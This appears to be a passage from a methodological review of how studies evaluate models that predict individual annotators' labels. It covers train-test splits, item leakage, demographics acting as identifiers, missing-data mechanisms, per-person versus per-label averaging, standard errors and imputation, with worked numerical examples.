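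The model was Llama 3 8B with a LoRA adapter and an output layer that picks one of the possible ratings. The content-only version received only the text. In the other versions, a line before the text gave the annotator's ID ("unique identifier 72"), their race, age, gender and education ("hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree"), or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random seeds and averaged the macro-F1 scores. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each possible rating, so rare ratings count as much as common ones.

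On the item split, adding demographics to the content-only baseline improved scores slightly in all five tasks. Adding IDs instead improved them much more, and using both made no substantial difference compared with IDs alone. The paper presents these scores only in charts. Their axis runs from 0.20 to 0.50, so even the best versions made many mistakes.

On the annotator split, IDs and demographics each gave at most a negligible improvement over the content-only baseline. The researchers expected this for IDs, since the model had never seen the test IDs. The result for demographics is more surprising, because if the model had learned on the item split how older women rate politeness, for example, that knowledge should have helped with older women it hadn't seen.

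Orlikowski and colleagues also prompted an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with the same demographics, without fine-tuning. This mostly made no difference or slightly lowered the scores, but it raised the F1 score for politeness by about 3 points.

### Rare demographics work as IDs

To find out why demographics had helped on the item split, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set with annotators who had the most common combinations. In the sentiment data, for example, 86 people were white women in their fifties with some college education.

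Demographics helped most for people with unique combinations and did not consistently help for people with common ones. A unique combination identifies a person as well as an ID does, so the model can learn that person's habits from it. When 86 people share a description, the model can learn from it only what they have in common, which seems to be very little.

The researchers consider another explanation, that people with rare combinations may have had experiences that strongly affect how they judge texts. The annotator split can't test this properly, because someone with a unique combination is never in both the training and test data. They think the combinations more likely acted as IDs, since actual IDs helped even more. Earlier work they cite also found that annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in labels, so a model may have little to learn from demographics.

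Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast earlier, in *You Are What You Annotate*. They gave BERT two learned vectors for each person, one for the person's identity and one that averages the labels they have given. On the sentiment data that Orlikowski and colleagues later used, the vectors raised accuracy from 47.1% to 64.6% for people in the training data but lowered it from 43.9% to 37.9% for new people. On four other datasets with many annotators, the vectors lowered accuracy for new people by less than one point. Deng and colleagues call that loss minimal, but a method for modelling individuals ought to do better than a model that has no information about them.

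They also tried writing the ID in front of the text, which lowered BERT's accuracy on all five datasets, even for people in the training data. Nearly the same method worked well with Llama 3, so a poor result with IDs on an item split may be due to the model rather than to a lack of personal information in the labels.

### When the test text is already in the training data

An annotator split puts different people in the training and test sets, but the same texts can appear in both. Suppose a model trains on labels from Ann, Ben and Carl, then predicts Dana's labels using their majority label for each text. It gets four of five right without reading the texts or learning anything about Dana. This problem, called item leakage, also affects random-cell splits. On an item split, the model would have no labels to look up because the test texts don't appear in the training set.

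Item leakage raises scores and can hide the benefit of knowing the person. Suppose half the texts are harsh and half are mild, and half the people are strict and half are lenient. Strict people call all the harsh texts and 40% of the mild ones offensive. Lenient people call 60% of the harsh texts and none of the mild ones offensive. On average, people call 80% of the harsh texts and 20% of the mild ones offensive.

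A model correctly classifies unseen texts as harsh or mild 70% of the time. Without information about the person, it does best by answering "offensive" whenever it classifies the text as harsh, which is correct 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). With information about whether the person is strict or lenient, it does better by answering "offensive" for every strict person and "not offensive" for every lenient one, which is correct 70% of the time.

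If the model has trained on many other people's labels for the same texts, it has learned which ones are harsh. Its best strategy is then to label the harsh texts offensive and the mild ones not offensive, whoever is judging.

| | New texts | Texts seen with other people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Content-only baseline | 62% | 80% |
| Model that also knows who is strict | 70% | 80% |
| Gain from knowing the person | 8 points | 0 points |

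The personalised model's accuracy rises by ten points although it has learned nothing more about people, so its 80% alone would misleadingly suggest that it personalises well. Researchers should therefore report the gain over a content-only baseline on the same split, which is the part of the score that comes from knowing the person. But this gain also depends on the split, and a test with leaked texts would wrongly suggest that knowing the person doesn't help with new texts. Accuracy makes this worse because it counts only the most probable answer. A measure based on probabilities, such as the usable information of Sorensen and colleagues, would still show that strict people are more likely to object.

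*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on real data by fine-tuning RoBERTa on one group of people's labels and testing it on another group's. One version of the training data excluded every test text, while the other could include test texts with the training group's labels. The model that used person IDs was also trained on a few labels from each test user, because otherwise it couldn't have used their IDs. The table shows F1 scores.

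| Dataset | New texts: content-only | New texts: with IDs | Gain | Seen texts: content-only | Seen texts: with IDs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 0.340 | 0.434 | +0.094 | 0.440 | 0.456 | +0.016 |
| EPIC (irony) | 0.555 | 0.534 | −0.021 | 0.579 | 0.586 | +0.007 |
| MHS (hate speech) | 0.688 | 0.692 | +0.004 | 0.696 | 0.697 | +0.001 |
| MD-Agreement (offensive tweets) | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.681 | +0.014 |
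| BREXIT (abusive tweets) | 0.567 | 0.512 | −0.055 | 0.592 | 0.554 | −0.038 |

Leakage had by far the largest effect on DICES, where the content-only baseline improved by 0.100 and most of the gain from IDs disappeared. DICES has 123 labels per conversation, enough to learn its average rating well, while the other datasets have only about three to five per text. The training data with leaked texts were also larger, which may account for some of the improvement. On EPIC, IDs went from harmful to slightly helpful, but differences this small could be chance.

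These results matter for the study by Orlikowski and colleagues because its annotator split allowed the same text in both training and test data. The split sizes show that every test text in the offensiveness, politeness and safety tasks also appeared in training, as did at least 99% of those in the other two tasks. The content-only baseline could therefore learn people's average judgment of nearly every test text, which may have reduced how much demographics could improve predictions.

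Lo and colleagues also tested demographics on new people, without using any of those people's labels. On DICES, demographics raised F1 by 0.060 when the texts were new but by only 0.013 when they weren't. On the three other datasets with demographic information, demographics changed F1 by at most 0.013 in either direction, with or without leakage. Orlikowski and colleagues' negative result may therefore be too pessimistic for chatbot safety tasks such as DICES, but leakage probably doesn't explain that result on most tasks.

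The usual way to prevent item leakage is to keep all versions of a text together, in either the training data or the test data. *Small Is Enough* does this for its rewriting task, where several AI-edited versions of a paragraph have the same original as their target. With a random split, the model could have trained on a paragraph it was later asked to write.

### Different people and texts, different conclusions

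Even when the type of split is fixed, the result depends on which people and texts end up in the test set. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tested the same model on two splits of one dataset. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen hateful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. On one split, demographic information raised AUC from 64.7% to 66.0%, while randomly reassigned demographics slightly lowered it. On the other, AUC was about 92.3% with or without demographics.

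To see what makes the difference, they drew 1,400 random splits of MHS, each holding out both people and comments, and compared the gain from demographics with the properties of each split. With three possible labels (hateful, unclear and not hateful), gains tended to be larger when people disagreed less about the training comments (a correlation of −0.32) and more about the test comments (0.26). This seems to be because consistent training labels are easier to learn from, and who is judging a test comment doesn't matter when everyone agrees about it.

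When the researchers removed the "unclear" label, disagreement about the test comments was no longer correlated with the gain (0.01), while the correlation with disagreement about the training comments strengthened to −0.89. They acknowledge that the properties they measured are related to one another, so the correlations don't show which ones matter. The 1,400 splits also reuse the same data, so they are far from independent. But they do show that whether a researcher who runs a single split concludes that demographics help can depend on which split they draw.

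Cai and Zafarani also used POPQUORN, the source of Orlikowski and colleagues' offensiveness data, but held back only comments because, they say, holding back people as well would have left too few labels. Gains from demographics were generally larger on POPQUORN than on MHS. For a small Qwen model, the gain was 7.5 points of AUC on POPQUORN and 0.6 on MHS. For a small Llama model, it was 2.4 points on POPQUORN and 0.5 on MHS.

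The researchers attribute this to POPQUORN's many divisive comments and small number of training texts. The item split is another possible explanation. The dataset has only 262 annotators, many with rare demographics, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that such demographics work as IDs in this dataset. Giving each annotator someone else's demographics, and keeping them the same throughout, could help separate the two explanations, because a rare description would still identify the annotator but would no longer be true of them.

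### Support sets and artificially small datasets

A support-set test needs people with enough labels for both adaptation and testing. Researchers often take people who gave thousands of labels and hide most of those labels. In the main example, the Reddit TLDR benchmark, Cai and colleagues drop everyone with fewer than 50 labels, which leaves 40 workers with about 3,750 pairs each. They divide each worker's pairs equally between training and testing, then cut the training half to 100 or 150 pairs for the 20 training workers and to 50 for the 20 new workers. They keep the full test half and repeat everything with 20 random divisions of the workers.

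With 100 pairs per training person, the methods learn from 3,000 pairs in total, or 2% of the roughly 150,000 available.

The main advantage of hiding labels is precise testing. Each person has about 1,875 test pairs, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of only about one point. In PRISM, where Cai and colleagues use the same procedure without hiding any labels, each participant has only about three conversations for adaptation and three for testing. Hiding labels also lets researchers compare results from different numbers of labels, using the same people and test pairs.

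A worker who has compared thousands of summaries has probably settled into consistent habits, so each of their labels may reveal more than a label from a new user with only 50. Dropping people with few labels also removes the people these methods are meant to help.

The choice of labels to keep also matters. Fifty labels drawn at random from all of a worker's labels can include some made after the worker labelled some of the test pairs. A real system would have only the person's first 50 labels, perhaps all from one sitting, and would have to predict later ones. If people's standards change over time, random selection makes the task too easy. Where a dataset has timestamps for its labels, researchers could use each person's earliest labels as the support set and test on later ones.

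Hiding labels can't make up for a small number of people. If true accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of five points, an average over 20 people would have a standard error of at least 1.1 points (5 ÷ √20), however many test pairs each person had. Judging by Barreto and colleagues' bound, 20 people is also a very small sample for learning how tastes differ.

On this benchmark, methods scored about the same on new people as on people from the training data. The content-only baseline scored 67.8% on both groups, while LoRe scored 68.1% on people from the training data and 68.6% on new people. A support set can evidently remove the disadvantage of being new, at least for methods that fit only a few weights per person. But Cai and colleagues conclude from the similar scores and the small gains over the baseline that most existing methods extract little personal information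 from so few labels.

### Which methods do best on each split?

Researchers mostly test a method on a split where it can work. Studies of IDs and per-person adapters tend to use item splits, while studies of shared rewards tend to use new people with support sets. The next table shows which method usually does best on each split.

| Split | Examples | What usually does best |
|---|---|---|
| By item | LeWiDi-2025; Chen and colleagues; Chung and colleagues; Orlikowski and colleagues | models trained on the person's own labels, through IDs, adapters or training texts grouped by person |
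| By annotator, without their labels | Orlikowski and colleagues; Deng and colleagues | the content-only baseline, or demographics by a small margin |
| By annotator, with a support set | Sorensen and colleagues; Bose and colleagues; Cai and colleagues | examples in the prompt of a trained model, or a few weights per person |
| By random cell | the graph model in Choi and colleagues' CoPL | methods that compare people's labels for the same texts |

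Some studies combine these splits without saying so. Deng and colleagues' test on known people uses the original split for two of the five datasets with many annotators. For the other three, they split each annotator's labels 70/30, apparently without keeping all the labels for a text on the same side. That would be a random-cell split, so the scores on those datasets may partly reflect item leakage. The effect can be large. CoPL, for example, was far more accurate at filling in missing choices than at judging new texts.

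A model can also do well on an item split by recognising the person rather than learning their preferences. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, used people's other comments to predict their verdicts on a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. On new disputes, the model was right 71.4% of the time with the five comments most similar to the dispute, 67.1% with five random comments and 68.8% with 30 similar ones.

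Henderson and colleagues report that about 70% of all verdicts cleared the person who asked, so always giving that verdict would be about as accurate as their best model. Even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret if the same commenters appeared in both the training and test sets, because the model could have recognised them from their comments, much as Orlikowski and colleagues' model recognised people from rare demographics.

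Few studies test IDs and few-shot prompting on the same new people, but Lo and colleagues did. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral five of each test user's labelled texts, chosen for their similarity to the text the model had to label. The examples raised Llama's F1 on four of the five datasets, including from 0.290 to 0.355 on DICES, but lowered it from 0.502 to 0.330 on BREXIT, which has only six annotators in total. They raised Mixtral's F1 on three datasets, including BREXIT, and lowered it slightly on the other two. The study didn't test other people's examples for comparison, so these changes don't show how much the models learned about the person and how much about the task.

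On DICES, the ranking depends on whether the test texts were in the fine-tuned model's training data. With new texts, Llama with five examples scored slightly higher than the content-only RoBERTa, at 0.355 against 0.340. RoBERTa with IDs scored higher than both, at 0.434, but it needed the new users' labels in its main training data. When the training data included other people's labels for the test texts, the content-only RoBERTa reached 0.440, far above the prompted model. That comparison alone would suggest that fine-tuning predicts new users better than prompting does, even though the fine-tuned model had no information about those users.

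## What do incomplete annotator rows do to the measured scores?

A train-test split can test predictions only against labels that people gave, so it measures accuracy only on the filled cells in the table of annotators and items. In LiteraryTaste 95% of the cells are empty, and in MultiPICo 99%. Whether the measured accuracy also holds for the empty cells depends on why they are empty.

### Why people leave cells empty

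Labels are often missing because the annotator was never asked for them. In DiscoGeM, crowd workers read pairs of sentences from novels, Wikipedia and European Parliament debates, and pick the connecting phrase that best links each pair. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) used this dataset to test models of individual workers. The 164 workers received random batches, and about ten of them labelled each pair, so random assignment left roughly 94% of the worker-by-pair table empty.

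Some annotators stop partway because they are bored, upset or out of time. If the items come in random order, the ones they never reached should resemble the ones they labelled. Annotators may also choose what to label, like the Reddit commenters in Henderson and colleagues' data, who pick which disputes to judge. Someone who comments only on disputes that make them angry will seem harsher in the data than they are.

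Annotators can also enter a label when they have no clear judgement. Two of the DiscoGeM workers often chose "no direct relation" when a pair was hard to interpret, and the model predicted this label for them too rarely. Yung and colleagues suggest letting people skip uncertain cases, though they warn that crowd workers may misuse the option. Skipping would also remove the hardest items from the test, so measured accuracy would rise without any improvement in the model.

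### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the pattern of missing values depends on. *Marformer* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a model that predicts missing ratings, gives the standard definitions. Let *x* be the complete table, including the labels people would have given in the empty cells, x_obs the labels they did give, and *r* the pattern of filled cells.

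Labels are missing completely at random if

P(r | x) = P(r)

so the pattern has nothing to do with anybody's judgements. An example is a project that draws four raters for each text by lot.

Labels are missing at random if

P(r | x) = P(r | x_obs)

so the pattern may depend on labels that people gave, but not on the missing ones. An example is a site that stops showing texts to anyone who has called five of them offensive. Researchers usually let the pattern depend on other recorded facts as well, such as the length of a text. Singh and colleagues point out that data are always missing at random when a program chooses each new question from the earlier answers, because the program can't see the answers it hasn't collected.

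Labels are "missing not at random" if whether a label is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for all the recorded data. This happens when people close a text that offends them without labelling it. The collected labels alone can't rule this out, because checking would require the missing ones.

If labels are missing completely at random and every item had the same chance of reaching a person, that person's test accuracy is a fair estimate for their empty cells. If labels are only missing at random, the estimate may need correcting. Suppose a person labels all 50 short texts in a collection but only 25 of the 50 long ones, chosen at random. A model that correctly predicts 90% of this person's labels on short texts and 60% on long ones will have a measured accuracy of 80%, but its accuracy is 75% over the whole row and 60% on the empty cells. Because text length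 is recorded, researchers can get the correct whole-row figure by counting each labelled long text twice.

No such correction is available when a label is missing because of what it would have been. Suppose a person would call 60 of 100 texts offensive but skips 30 of those 60. Two very crude models then have these accuracies.

| Model | 70 labelled texts | 30 empty cells | All 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
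| Always "offensive" | 43% | 100% | 60% |
| Always "not offensive" | 57% | 0% | 40% |

The test ranks the two models in the wrong order, and more labels collected in the same way wouldn't help.

Gaps can also mislead a model that learns how people's judgements are related, even when labels are missing at random. Two moderators can illustrate an abstract example by Singh and colleagues. Ann judges every post, and Ben mostly reviews posts that Ann has called offensive. Suppose that if both judged everything, they would agree that 40% of posts are offensive and 40% are not, while only Ann would object to 10% and only Ben to the other 10%. Ann would then agree with 80% of Ben's "not offensive" labels. But if Ben reviews 90% of the posts Ann objected to and 10% of the others, Ann agrees with only 31% of his recorded "not offensive" labels. A model trained on these records would learn that when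 Ben calls a post "not offensive", Ann probably calls it offensive.

### Averaging over labels or over people

If some people received far more items than others, the average score depends on how researchers weight each person, even when labels are missing completely at random.

Suppose a test covers ten people with 400 test labels each, whom a method predicts with 80% accuracy, and ninety people with 20 test labels each, whom it predicts with 60% accuracy. Averaged over labels, its accuracy is

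(10 × 400 × 0.80 + 90 × 20 × 0.60) ÷ 5,800 = 73.8%

and averaged over people, it is

(10 × 0.80 + 90 × 0.60) ÷ 100 = 62%

The ten prolific people supply 69% of the labels, so they dominate the average over labels. Leonardelli and colleagues averaged item by item for the LeWiDi competition, which gives yet another weighting.

The average over labels is right for a moderation service that wants to know what share of its decisions a model would match, provided the same people keep doing the same share of the work. The average over people is better for an assistant that should suit each of its users. Since the two can differ by this much, a paper should report both and average the content-only baseline the same way for each.

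The average over people can also be higher than the average over labels. *QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of individual annotators on images and video clips. In one of its datasets, AMER, 13 people labelled the emotion in 5,207 clips from films and television series. Ten people labelled about 1,000 clips each, and the other three labelled nearly all of them. The model predicted the ten people's labels with 92% to 95% accuracy and the other three's with 59%, 61% and 40%. The paper reports the average over people, 84%. If each person's share of the test labels matches their share of all labels, the average over labels is about 69%.

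It's odd that the three prolific annotators are so much harder to predict than the other ten people, since they have five times as many labels. The clips that the ten labelled may have been easier. If so, the 93% accuracy wouldn't carry over to the four fifths of the collection they never labelled. Scoring predictions for the three prolific annotators on those same clips would help settle this.

Even the average number of labels per person depends on how it is calculated. The paper's abstract gives 3,118 for AMER, which is the midpoint between the two groups' averages of 1,040 and 5,195. The average over all 13 people is 1,999.

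### How precise is one person's score?

The standard error of a method's accuracy for one person is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test labels. The same formula gives the standard error of the person's leaning. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points with 10 test labels, 6.5 with 50 and 2.3 with 400.

Scores from short rows exaggerate how much a method's accuracy varies from person to person. Suppose a method is right 70% of the time for everybody, and each person has ten test labels. About one person in seven will score 50% or less, and about one in seven will score 90% or more. A chart of these scores would seem to show that the method serves some people very badly, even though all the differences are due to chance.

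As with people's leanings, subtracting the sampling variance gives a better idea of the real differences. If measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 16 points and each comes from ten labels, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about

√(16² − 14.5²) = 7 points

Averaging over many people reduces the noise, but the average stays noisier when short rows count as much as full ones. In the example with 100 people, the random choice of test items gives a standard error of 1.0 point for the average over people and 0.6 for the average over labels.

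### Comparing two methods fairly

Two methods tested on the same labels tend to fail on the same difficult items, and a paired test takes advantage of this. Suppose method A gets 280 of 400 labels right and method B gets 264, or 70% and 66%. If these were results from two separate samples, the difference would have a standard error of 3.3 points, and a lead of four points could easily be chance. But suppose only A is right on 28 labels, only B is right on 12, and on the other 360 they are both right or both wrong. With *b* and *c* for the 28 and the 12, the standard error of the difference is

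√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(40 − 16² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 1.6 points

The lead is now two and a half standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck.

This calculation treats the 400 labels as independent, which is reasonable if they all come from one person. With many people it understates the uncertainty, because a method that suits someone tends to be right on many of that person's labels. Suppose a method averages 70% accuracy across 50 people with 100 test labels each. The ordinary formula for 5,000 labels gives a standard error of 0.65 points. If true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of that average as an estimate for the population these people came from is about 1.5 points.

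The simplest remedy is to calculate the difference between the two methods separately for each person. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by the square root of the number of people, is a standard error that accounts for the clustering. Researchers can also use a bootstrap that draws people with replacement, keeping each person's data together, and recalculates the result each time.

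Error bars reflect only the variation from whatever was resampled. In their experiments with simulated ratings, Singh and colleagues resample judges when they vary the number of judges and items when they vary the number of items. On real data they resample only conversations, so those error bars don't show how results would change with different judges. Yung and colleagues use a resampled paired t-test, which pairs the methods' scores from repeated runs. These runs aren't independent because they use the same collection of labels, so the test can produce significant results too easily.

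Par and VariErr NLI each have four annotators, which is too few to conclude much about people in general. If two methods were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that one of them beat the other for all four people. The standard errors of about 2.5 points given earlier for Chen and colleagues' results apply only to new items judged by those same four people.

### Do people with fewer labels get worse predictions?

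Lowmanstone and colleagues tried to answer this question with their 46 datasets and 15 algorithms. They kept at most 10,000 texts and 500 people from each dataset. The algorithms included simple averages, matrix factorisation, neural networks with a separate output for each annotator, and TabFM, a general model for filling in tables.

They shuffled each dataset's labels and first moved labels into the training set until every person and every text had at least one there. Then they took 5% of the labels from the end of the remaining list as the test set and trained on everything else. This is a random-cell split, so the algorithms had trained on at least one person's label for every test text.

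Under this procedure, people with fewer training labels also tend to have fewer test labels. Because everyone must appear in training, a person with only one label is never in the test set. Even without that rule, a person with 10 labels would have a 60% chance of having none in a random 5% test set, while a person with 100 labels would have less than a 1% chance. People with no test labels drop out of the results, so the study provides the least evidence about people with the shortest rows.

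For each combination of algorithm, dataset and person, the researchers calculated the mean squared error and divided it by the square of the rating scale's range. They then fitted a regression:

error = α + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × log(1 + test labels) + remainder

The constant α is separate for each pairing of an algorithm with a dataset, so the regression only compares people within the same dataset. Disagreement is the share of other annotators who gave a different label to the same text, averaged over the person's texts. Sparsity is the share of texts that the person didn't label. All three predictors are in standard deviations from the dataset's average. The regression gives more weight to people with more test labels, and its standard errors allow for clustering by annotator and by algorithm within each dataset.

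| Predictor | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with others | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Sparsity | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

A person one standard deviation above average in disagreement had an error 0.025 higher. When both the annotator and the algorithm answer only yes or no, that is 2.5 more mistakes in 100 answers. Sparsity had no significant effect, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a large effect of the kind the regression measures. Leaving out any one of the six families of algorithms hardly changed either result. The effect of disagreement also held when the researchers resampled the 16 families of datasets 10,000 times.

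The result for disagreement is easy to believe because several of the algorithms rely on other people's ratings of the same text, and one simply predicts their average. Such methods will do badly for people who often disagree with the group, whether because they have unusual taste or answer carelessly.

Yung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different test, which used new items. They used the method of Deng and colleagues, which gives each person learned vectors, and split the workers at the median number of training labels. The less active half had 93 training labels on average and the more active half had 540. With five possible labels, accuracy was 85% for the less active workers and 84% for the more active ones. With 17, it was 43% and 44%. Accuracy depended much more on workers' agreement with the majority. With 17 labels, it was 25% for the workers who agreed least with others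 and 44% for those who agreed most.

### Why the sparsity result says little about short rows

Sparsity is the share of all texts that a person hasn't labeled, so it is a poor measure of how much a method can learn about them. In a dataset of 10,000 texts, going from 10 labels to 100 lowers a person's sparsity by only 0.9 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 3,000 lowers it by 20. The regression therefore depends mostly on differences between people who already have many labels, for whom additional labels probably add little. In Sorensen and colleagues' prompting experiments, the first eight examples brought most of the improvement.

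Adjusting for the number of test labels may also have hidden some of the effect of sparsity. The split gives people with many training labels many test labels too, so if short rows do lead to worse predictions, the regression could assign part of that effect to the number of test labels. The researchers had good reason to adjust, since the split had created this correlation, but using a fixed number of test labels per person would have avoided the problem.

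Of the 46 datasets, 28 also contain little evidence on the question. In 20 of them, people have fewer than five labels on average. In the other eight, everybody labelled everything, so there are no differences in sparsity before the split. However, these 28 datasets have only about a fifth of all the labels, so the weighting keeps them from dominating the result.

People with many labels may also differ from people with few in other ways that affect how predictable they are. If prolific workers hurry and make more mistakes, for example, their longer rows would make them easier to predict but their mistakes would make them harder, and the two effects could cancel out. Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational and that they didn't measure what happens when someone's data are removed. They also left prompted language models out of the main experiment because preliminary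 tests were expensive and showed no improvement over existing methods, so the result doesn't extend to few-shot prompting.

### Deleting labels instead of comparing people

Researchers can avoid these problems by deleting labels at random and retraining. When Zhang and colleagues removed 40% of the annotations, QuMAB lost about a fifth of its accuracy on average. On AMER, its accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, and that of the best earlier method, PADL, fell from 79% to 58%.

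The same kind of model can get much worse when labels are removed, even though people with few labels aren't always the hardest to predict, and both patterns appear in AMER. But this experiment removed labels from everybody, and QuMAB learns partly from similarities between annotators, so some of the loss may come from having less data about other people. The drop is also steep for annotators who still had about 600 labels or more, whereas Chung and colleagues' encoder for LiteraryTaste lost only about six points when they cut a reader's training pairs from 90 to 15. Results from images and video, with at most 13 annotators, may not carry over to text.

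A cleaner experiment would start with people who have at least 500 labels and set aside 100 of each person's labels for testing. It would then train a model twice, once with the other 400 labels from each person and once with only 20 labels per person for a randomly chosen half of the people and the same 400 for the rest. In the half that lost labels, the difference between each person's two scores would show how much losing 380 labels changes the score. The differences for everyone else would show how much scores vary between training runs.

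### Filling in the gaps

Imputation fills empty cells with predicted labels. A simple method uses the average of the person's other ratings, or the average of other people's ratings of the same text. More complicated methods combine information from both. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the simple averages, especially the average of other people's ratings, can beat all the more complicated methods on some datasets.

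Imputation can be useful when researchers need a result that depends on every annotator's judgement. For example, if different people labelled each item, a majority vote partly reflects who was asked. Zhang and colleagues hid some of the test labels in AMER and checked how often a vote on the remaining labels matched the vote on all the collected ones. They then filled the gaps with predicted labels and took the vote again.

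| Labels hidden | Remaining labels only | Gaps filled by PADL | Gaps filled by QuMAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 86% | 89% |
| 30% | 85% | 87% | 92% |
| 40% | 81% | 83% | 88% |

Filling in the missing labels helped at every level of missing data. QuMAB did better with 30% of the labels hidden than with 20%, which suggests that these scores vary by a few points by chance. The comparison is fair because the final evaluation uses people's actual labels.

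Imputed labels are unsuitable for testing a method's accuracy. Suppose 20% of a table's labels are real and a model has filled in the rest. A new method matches 65% of the real labels but 95% of the imputed ones, because it resembles the model that produced them. Tested on the whole table, the method would appear to be 89% accurate (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.95), though most of that score measures how similar the two models are.

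Imputed labels also tend to be too regular. A model that always fills in the most probable answer leaves out people's slips and may make unusual people look more typical. Singh and colleagues suggest drawing each missing rating at random from the predicted probabilities and repeating this many times. The spread of results across the filled tables shows how much uncertainty the missing ratings cause, but it doesn't include any error in the predicted probabilities.

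### Scoring the same labels every time

Marformer is a transformer that predicts a probability distribution for every missing rating in a table. It represents each rating as a token and takes into account which ratings share an item, a judge or a criterion. During training, it hides 15% of the known ratings at a time and learns to predict them from the others. Singh and colleagues justify this method only for ratings that are missing completely at random. Otherwise, the hidden ratings may follow different patterns from the ones nobody collected, as in the example of Ann and Ben.

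One experiment simulated 50 judges who rated items on nine criteria, with four judges drawn at random for each item. The test block was fixed at 100 items and 10 judges. A complete block would have 9,000 ratings, but the random assignment produced only 639. The model could see 323 of these, and the other 316 were hidden and used for scoring.

The test set was the same 316 ratings at every training size, from 100 items to 4,000, so a change in the score couldn't come from a change in the test set, unlike in SynthesizeMe's learning curve for Chatbot Arena. The test set is still small. Its ratings come from at most 71 judge-item pairs, and ratings within a pair are related, so they carry less information than 316 independent ratings would.

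Singh and colleagues also used real ratings of 225 conversations between people and a chatbot. At most three of the 24 human judges rated each conversation, while GPT-4o mini rated every conversation. For 25 test conversations, the researchers hid all 666 human ratings and left GPT-4o mini's ratings visible. They scored predictions only where a human rating existed.

With 175 training conversations, Marformer's average loss was 1.007 nats, compared with 1.112 for a baseline that used only how often each judge gave each rating on each criterion. These losses mean that Marformer typically assigned a probability of 37% to the judge's actual rating, compared with 33% for the baseline. With only ten training conversations, Marformer's loss was 1.95, much worse than the 1.39 that comes from giving all four possible ratings equal probability.

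These results apply to the empty cells only if the collected ratings are a random sample of the ratings the annotators would have given. Singh and colleagues state that they didn't verify this. Random assignment would support this assumption, provided nobody later kept or dropped ratings because of their values. Researchers who can still reach the annotators can check by asking them to fill in a random sample of the empty cells. With 400 new labels spread over many people, a ten-point gap between the old cells and the new ones would be easy to detect.
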